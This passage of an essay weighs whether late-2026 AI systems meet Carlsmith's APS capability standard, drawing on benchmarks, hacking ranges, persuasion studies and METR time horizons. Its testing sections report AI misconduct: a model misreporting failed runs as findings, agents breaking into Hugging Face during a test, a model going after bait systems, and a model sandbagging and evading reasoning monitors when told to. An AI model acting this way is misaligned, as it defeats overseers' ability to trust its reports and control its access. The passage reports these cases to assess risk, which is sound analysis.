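LeCun made these remarks during an extraordinary year for AI in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list the main events in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released solutions to hundreds of other open questions. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

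Alpöge published the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) he denied that it shows AGI has arrived. Alpöge guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing similar. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry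 Kasparov in 1997, which did not generalise to much else.

He is right that one proof, made with expert help, is poor evidence of general ability. The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about law. LeCun's exception for "predictable" sequences now has to cover a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859. The results don't refute his claim about the physical world, but they show that a system can become very capable without whatever he thinks is missing.

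Marcus's point about checking is more useful, because the tasks that bring power differ in how easily anyone can check the results. It is usually clear whether a hack got into a network, and engineers can test software automatically. Persuasion, military strategy and laboratory science give slower and more ambiguous feedback. If AI improves mainly where computers can check its work, superhuman hackers would probably arrive well before superhuman strategists. A superhuman hacker might have advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense but lack the strategic awareness required of an APS system.

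De Toffoli and Duede object instead that a proof should give people insight, and this one is almost unreadable. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as 60,000 pages, after Alpöge admitted that his original figure of 250,000 was a joke. The lack of insight may be a serious loss for mathematics, but it is no reason to worry less about what AI systems can do, since a cyberattack that nobody understood would do just as much damage.

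### A technical plateau

Progress could also stop for a reason nobody has yet identified. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways humanity might survive AI into four types. In two of them, AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten human survival, either because the science proves too hard (a "technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research (a "cultural plateau").

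They give three reasons to doubt a technical plateau. First, once AI systems are about as capable as people, they could help to improve AI, and each improvement might speed up the next, though research might also get harder as it advances. Second, as Karnofsky also argued, AI systems at roughly human level could be dangerous if there were enough of them, so a plateau just below superintelligence might not be low enough to prevent the danger. Third, recent progress suggests that AGI is coming, since language models have improved predictably and gained new abilities as developers used more computing power on them.

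They mention two objections to the last of these reasons: the view that planning will never come from making language models larger, and the worry that developers will run out of human text. They reply that such obstacles matter more over the next few decades than over millennia. This is a good reply to their own question, whether humanity will survive for thousands of years, but it helps much less with questions about 2070. A plateau that began in 2030 and lasted fifty years would make Carlsmith's premise false but would hardly matter on their timescale.

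Trends alone can't rule out such a plateau. LeCun remarked in 2015, in a passage that Landgrebe and Smith quote, that the first part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential. But anyone who predicts a plateau by 2030 needs a reason to expect progress to level off by then, and the critics' past predictions have not held up well. For example, mathematics seemed a likely area for language models to stop improving.

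### A lasting ban

Cappelen and colleagues consider several kinds of ban. Governments could allow present systems and forbid more powerful ones, but the line between the two would be unclear. They could also outlaw machine learning altogether, or even programming languages. Enforcement might come from a treaty like the one on chemical weapons, a taboo like the one against human cloning, or controls on the specialised chips that developers need.

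The authors doubt that any of this would be easy. People disagree about whether AI threatens their survival. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the evidence for such danger as "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". Companies and governments also have a lot to gain from better AI, and giving it up will get harder as the economy comes to depend on it. Even if they all agreed the risk was too great, each could still fear its rivals would carry on.

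An accident might turn people against building such systems. The airship industry collapsed after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them. Cappelen and colleagues add that none of their examples of learning from accidents has held back a technology for a thousand years. If the premise is only about what happens by 2070, though, a ban would have to last only a few decades, which is much more plausible.

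An AI system that the law forbids may still be possible and affordable to build. In that case, Carlsmith's first premise is true, and the ban works by stopping people from building the system. Similarly, after Three Mile Island it was still physically possible to build reactors in the United States, and other countries kept building them. A ban on research could make the premise false, because if nobody does the experiments or makes the chips, nobody may learn how to build an APS system by 2070.

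The reason behind a forecast affects how people should use it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% probability to APS systems by 2035 because she thinks the science is hard, and another gives 20% because he expects governments to step in. The first forecast is some reason to think a ban is less urgent, but the second isn't, because it assumes that governments will act.

Many forecasts assume, openly or not, that nobody will slow AI down on purpose. Anyone who extends a trend in computing power, for example, assumes that companies will remain free to buy the chips. A later government ban wouldn't by itself make such a forecast wrong, but the forecast also doesn't estimate how likely a ban is.

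Deliberate slowdowns have so far been small. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In November, Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI. An eleven-day pause makes little difference to a forecast for 2028 and even less to one for 2070. A two-year court-ordered halt could make a 2028 forecast badly wrong, but would matter little for 2070 unless it became permanent.

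## What tests of today's systems show

An APS system has to plan, be strategically aware and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power. The best models of late 2026 clearly plan, and they may be close to the best humans at hacking. The evidence on the rest of Carlsmith's list is weaker, partly because few tests compare AI with the best humans. Most compare it with an ordinary professional or only record whether it succeeded.

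| Part of the APS description | Do the best systems meet it? | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | In parts of mathematics | Computers can check proofs, but not most other research |
| Engineering | Probably not yet | The test projects are small |
| Hacking | Possibly | The hardest simulated network had no active defenders |
| Persuasion | Unclear | Trials measure the effects of short conversations |
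| Strategy | Unclear | Games and simulations are much simpler than business or war |
| Agentic planning | Yes | The plans cover hours or days, not months |
| Strategic awareness | Partly | The tests cover a narrow range of situations |

### Research and engineering

The clearest cases of AI outperforming the best human researchers are the mathematical results of 2026, such as the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and, with Alpöge's guidance, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Open problems are better evidence than most benchmarks because no model could have memorised the answers. But most research that brings power, such as work on weapons or new materials, depends on experiments, and proof-checkers can't detect a badly designed experiment.

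Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran on other language models. GPT-6 Astra allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

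The Remote Labor Index is a useful test of engineering because it uses real freelance jobs, including computer-aided design, architecture and web apps, as well as animation and audio. It has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional produced. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score as the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

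The best score rose from 2.5% (6 projects) to 16.1% (about 39) in eight months. That is fast progress, but the professional still did better on about five projects in six. The average project is worth $600 and many aren't engineering, so the index doesn't show whether AI could design a power station or a missile.

GDPx, a newer benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, comes closer to testing the kinds of engineering that bring power. Its 206 tasks span fields that include chip design, hardware design and materials science. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-6 Astra, first overall but calls it bad at software engineering, an area where AI companies have invested heavily.

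### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests hacking on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

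The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
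| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models during the attacks. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Three conditions made the attacks easier. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work. No security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that a setup error gave the model more access than the institute had intended.

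The missing safeguards matter least here, because they limit what the public can do with the model, while the capability premise is about what developers can build. The missing defenders matter much more. A security team that noticed an intruder could disconnect machines and change passwords, and fifteen hours would give it some time to do so. It is also unclear how the models would have done without the extra access. GPT-6.2 Astra won all twelve times, so it can reliably beat this network under these conditions, but the test covered only one network.

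Other tests cover more targets. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, uses real software and hardware in its FrontierCyber challenges. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges (up from Sol's 14%), 30% on Medium ones (up from 15%) and 39% on Hard ones (up from 17%). Neither model solved any Elite challenge. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for AI.

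*Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models develop attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that let it run commands on the browser's host computer.

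These results suggest that the models are probably better than most professional hackers at parts of the job, but they don't show that the models are better than the best hackers. A strong human team might also have broken into Zero Energy, and the Elite challenges remain unsolved. However, Carlsmith's definition allows for many systems working together, and these systems are cheap to run. At the median cost, someone with $168,000 could use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack a thousand networks like Zero Energy, which no human team could do in a week.

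### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues, is one of the largest controlled studies of AI persuasion. Almost 77,000 people in Britain took part in its three experiments, which used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. Where the training and instructions made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

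That study is good evidence that developers can make models more persuasive if they try, but it doesn't compare the models with skilled human persuaders. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) did compare a model with people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and human volunteers, who could earn a bonus for success, tried to talk people taking a quiz into right or wrong answers. The model was more persuasive than the volunteers, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one.

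The result is relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Wrong answers cost the quiz-takers money, so when the model persuaded them to choose one, it got them to act against their interests in a small way. But the experiment doesn't refute the prediction, because the human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than trained negotiators or con artists.

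Both studies measured the effects of brief conversations with people who had agreed to take part and had little at stake. An AI system trying to persuade an officer to disobey orders, or an engineer to hand over a password, would face someone with strong reasons to refuse and colleagues to consult. But it might have months to build trust, which could make persuasion easier. The models in these studies are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

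### Strategy and long projects

Strategy is the hardest ability on the list to test, because real strategy involves opponents who adapt and results that may take years to appear. Researchers mostly test it with games and simulations. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Players build a deck of cards over many fights, so early choices have consequences much later. But the rules are fixed, the computer-controlled enemies don't learn, and the game has harder difficulty settings.

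Simulated businesses are a little closer to real life. In *Vending-Bench*, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson (2025) had models run a vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task was easy, but the simulation was long. Although some models made a profit in most runs, every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. Models have improved greatly since then, so the study is now more useful for showing how models fail at long projects than for estimating how often they do.

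AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, tests AI models on office projects that would last several weeks. The models must work from thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best performer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

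The 3% figure understates the models' ability, since good human work might also miss a criterion or two. The 31 tasks are more informative, because half marks is a low standard. Anyone planning to take over a company or a country would need to draw conclusions from similarly messy documents, some of them written to mislead.

### Planning and strategic awareness

In 2021 Carlsmith couldn't tell whether GPT-3 did anything like planning. The Zero Energy results leave little doubt that its successors plan. By his standard, a model is planning if the easiest way to predict what it will do next is to ask what would help it reach its objective. That is true of a model that spends fifteen hours trying to get into a network, testing its guesses and building a new tool when it needs one.

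Strategic awareness is harder to establish. A chatbot can easily explain why a politician needs allies, but to meet Carlsmith's definition, a system must use that kind of knowledge when it makes its own plans. No standard test measures this, so the evidence comes from experiments that OpenAI designed for other purposes.

One test followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then simulated versions of the hardest tasks, with surrounding security systems as bait. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the bait in 56% of the tests instead of solving its assigned task. It seems to have recognised that unauthorised access would be useful. GPT-6 Astra never tried to reach the bait. OpenAI had trained it to respect such limits, so this result is evidence about its behaviour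 and probably doesn't mean that it understands less.

Another experiment tested whether a model could evade the monitors that OpenAI uses to check the reasoning its models write down before they act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. To succeed, it had to work out what the monitors would flag and plan around that. OpenAI had instructed the model to try, so the result is better evidence that it can deceive its overseers than that it would do so without being told to.

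Both experiments involve computer systems close to the model, but Carlsmith's definition also covers power over people and institutions. Language models contain a lot of knowledge about politics and business, but nobody has shown how well they use it in long plans of their own.

On a generous reading of Carlsmith's standard, the best systems of late 2026 may already be APS systems, because they hack extremely well, plan, and have at least some strategic awareness. A stricter reader could object that nobody has shown that they hack better than the best humans or that their awareness extends far beyond the task at hand. Carlsmith's standard is low, so meeting it is less alarming than it sounds.

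### Epoch's study of its own work

Epoch AI's study of its own work shows how poorly the best models can do on other tasks. Its researchers drew up realistic tasks from their jobs, including designing graphics, planning research projects and writing short articles, and graded the results as they would an employee's. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to AI.

In October 2026 the study covered six models and 11 tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

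A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job because, as Hong and colleagues explain, the models may be meeting the easier requirements and missing the hard ones. The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. For instance, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while a human designer made a simple one. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own work to better work by humans.

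The finding that no model passed any task is slightly weaker evidence of AI's limits than it seems. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks once AI can do them, AI will always fail the ones that remain. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though they fell short of what Epoch expects from its own staff. The tasks also come from a single small organisation, whose staff graded the results.

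Even so, the study is strong evidence that present systems have not reached AGI in any demanding sense. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor who writes about using AI, reached a milder verdict after trying the model before its release. He judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He said "almost" because the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

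Epoch's results matter less under the APS standard, because a system that could break into military networks would be just as dangerous if it made ugly charts. But Epoch also found other weaknesses. An AI system that mistook a failed experiment for a discovery, or couldn't tell whether its first idea was a good plan, would have trouble with any long campaign in which nobody corrected its mistakes.

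### The companies' danger thresholds

AI companies have their own definitions of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
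| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It called this a precaution because it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice in the way the framework describes. It released its first model with a High cybersecurity rating in February 2026. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level in any area. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

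The AI Security Institute said its results support the rating for both models. Zero Energy fits the second version of the Critical cyber threshold better than the first. The models broke into a well-protected target by their own methods, as the second version describes, but the target was one simulated network, not the "many" real ones in the first version. The best evidence for the first version is OpenAI's own finding that Astra discovered new flaws in a browser and an operating system.

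The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back some larger training runs for longer. It released Astra on 3 September with extra monitoring and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was already revising the rules.

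Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks with different thresholds. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains why Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't concluded that Opus 4 had this ability, but could no longer rule it out. Its policy at the time also had a threshold for accelerating AI research, but no formal one for cyber capabilities.

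Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and adds a level for manipulation, which a model reaches if it can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The framework also discusses models that understand their circumstances well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. This is close to what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered an early warning for cyberattacks, which Google sets below the threshold itself.

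These thresholds mark severe harm, which is much less than existential catastrophe. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Eight thousand deaths would be about one person in a million. Even the financial figure is below the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and his argument needs two further premises after that. The Critical thresholds are higher, and OpenAI says a new pathogen could kill millions, but humanity could recover from that too.

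Most of the thresholds also concern what a person could do with the model's help. A chatbot that taught a novice to make a known pathogen would be rated High in biology even if it could not plan. The ability closest to Carlsmith's worry is what OpenAI calls autonomous replication and adaptation, which means surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gathering resources without relying on the abilities in the other categories. In 2025 OpenAI listed this ability as a subject for research but set no High or Critical level for it, because the company did not think its account of the threat was mature enough. A company could therefore report every threshold its models had crossed without saying how close they were to taking power.

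### Opponents, months and unfamiliar situations

An AI system trying to take power would have opponents who would investigate anything odd, share what they learned, and use AI systems of their own. Someone could build a cyber range with a live security team, which would be a fairer test than Zero Energy. But its defenders would be protecting a simulated company for a few days, and would not respond as a government would if it believed the country was under attack.

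Time is another difficulty. Researchers can estimate time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete, but a test that takes six months is out of date before it ends. Small risks also add up. If a system had a 1% chance each day of making a mistake that ruined its plan, its chance of getting through 180 days would be:

0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.16

A one-day test would almost always miss the problem. The calculation assumes that the system never detects and repairs such mistakes or gets better at avoiding them. A system that could do either might last much longer, but a one-day test wouldn't show that.

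Developers train models on large numbers of practice tasks, and a good score on a similar task may not carry over to a new one. OpenAI could check this for hacking by collecting newer software flaws. But no AI has attempted to overthrow humanity, so there are no past attempts to collect, and nobody could safely run a realistic one.

Tests can also make a system look weaker than it is. The testers may give it poor tools or too little time, or the system may underperform on purpose. GPT-6 Astra underperformed on purpose without being detected when OpenAI told it to, and a more capable system might do so without instruction. A low score is good evidence of low ability only if the testers have reason to think the system was trying to do well.

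## Trends in measured capability

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%, after which the benchmark can't measure further progress. Projecting a trend over many years requires a measure that works for both weak and strong models. The best known is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025.

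### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four file names, take seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

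METR got these times by hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average and taking the geometric mean of how long their successful attempts took. Its researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which it had no human timings.

METR then ran each model about eight times on every task and marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

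probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours might have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, which is five times shorter. That model should succeed on about 20% of attempts at ten-hour tasks, because the curve relating success rate to task length is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

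A model with a two-hour time horizon is expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The horizon is often misread as the time the model spends working, but models usually finish several times faster than people do. The success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely between them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

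### Faster doubling, wider error ranges

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, almost twelve doublings in six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to all the leading models and found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate.

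In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates, which raised the number of tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but it fell to 131 days (range 107 to 161) for models released since 2023 and to 89 days for those released since 2024.

The table gives some of the January estimates and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, whose brain-based model Carlsmith used, now works at METR.

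| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

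The January figures for recent models are a little high. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to about a quarter (METR, 2026).

The error ranges widen because METR was running out of hard tasks. If a model passes nearly every task, there is little evidence about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

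Some of the apparent speed-up may also come from measuring capability by task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through the easier range after 2023, which would make progress in those years look faster than it was. Above 30 minutes, METR's assumption is close to correct, so the problem matters less for models already well past that length.

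The human completion times are another weak point. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between its testers. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's better testers tended to get the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

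The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how much an AI's measured time horizon can depend on the human testers it is compared with. The post defines the horizon as the task length at which the AI's success rate curve crosses the human one. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's testers, so the curves cross only at the absurd length in the title. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same method would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of 36 minutes. This is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as a comparison with the best humans.

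In METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful.

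### Extrapolating to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's version 1.1 tasks could measure reliably, the number of doublings needed is:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

That takes about 12 months if the doubling time is 3.5 months, which lies between the estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. It takes 24 months at the original doubling time of seven months.

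The table below uses Claude Opus 4.6 because it's better to start from a model that METR measured. It uses the model's central estimate and both ends of its error range. The last row uses the model's 80% horizon, which Todd puts at about an hour (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

| Starting point, February 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at 3.5 months each | Date at 7 months each |
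|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 3.8 | March 2027 | May 2028 |
| 66 hours (top of range) | 1.3 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 5.3 hours (bottom of range) | 5.0 | July 2027 | January 2029 |
| 1 hour (80% success) | 7.4 | April 2028 | June 2030 |

The central estimate is between early 2027 and mid-2028. Kwa and colleagues used the same kind of extrapolation in 2025 and got a later range, mid-2028 to mid-2031. By the same calculation, the best models of December 2026 should have time horizons of roughly 32 to 87 hours, well beyond what METR's older tasks could measure.

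The forecast date for a month-long horizon is sensitive to both the doubling time and the required success rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays it by one to two years. The gap between the two horizons may also have grown, since in Todd's figures the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 14 times its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for 2025 models.

All these dates depend on the trend continuing at a constant rate. It could slow down if companies run out of money or easy improvements, or speed up if AI does more of the research. The trend line does not show which will happen.

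### Why a month of software work is not a danger threshold

A model with a month-long horizon would be an impressive programmer, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to replace a company's software engineers, as an Automated Coder would. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can score most of the results. METR reports on its *Notes* page that maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

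The people METR timed were also new to the code they worked on. Kwa and colleagues found that, on some tasks from METR's own projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer 167 hours might take someone who knows the project 9 to 33 hours, or about one to four working days.

Time horizons in other fields can be much shorter than in software. Those in mathematics are similar, but *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer as a person would. If that ratio held, a model with a month-long software horizon would have a horizon of about two to four hours on these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could make coffee in a real kitchen only if the job took a person about two minutes. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*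 (METR, 2025) examined whether progress in other fields is also exponential. In many of them it seems to be, so they may be some years behind software rather than stuck.

METR's tests fall short of the APS standard mainly because they don't measure strategic awareness or persuasion, and because they compare models with ordinary professionals instead of the best humans. A superhuman AI researcher would also have to choose promising questions, which takes judgement similar to the kind that models lacked in METR's November tests. A month-long horizon would be stronger evidence about hacking than about these other abilities, because METR's tasks include cybersecurity.

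*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

Naam's projected horizons are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the comparison partly tests the conversion. But the direction of his result agrees with METR's finding that models do worse on messy tasks. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay the dates for real work by 18 months at the fast rate, or almost three years at the slow one, without changing the trend. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. This is more worrying for forecasters, because the delay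 will keep getting longer if the slower growth continues.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (37 at the time of Todd's article), so it does not depend on a single set of tasks. It can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test. For example, if GPT-4 and a second model were tested on one benchmark, and the second model and a third were tested on a harder one, ECI's statistical model can estimate how GPT-4 compares with the third.

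The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best explain the scores. A model is likely to do well on benchmarks whose difficulty is below its ability. Examiners use a similar method to compare students who took different exams. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

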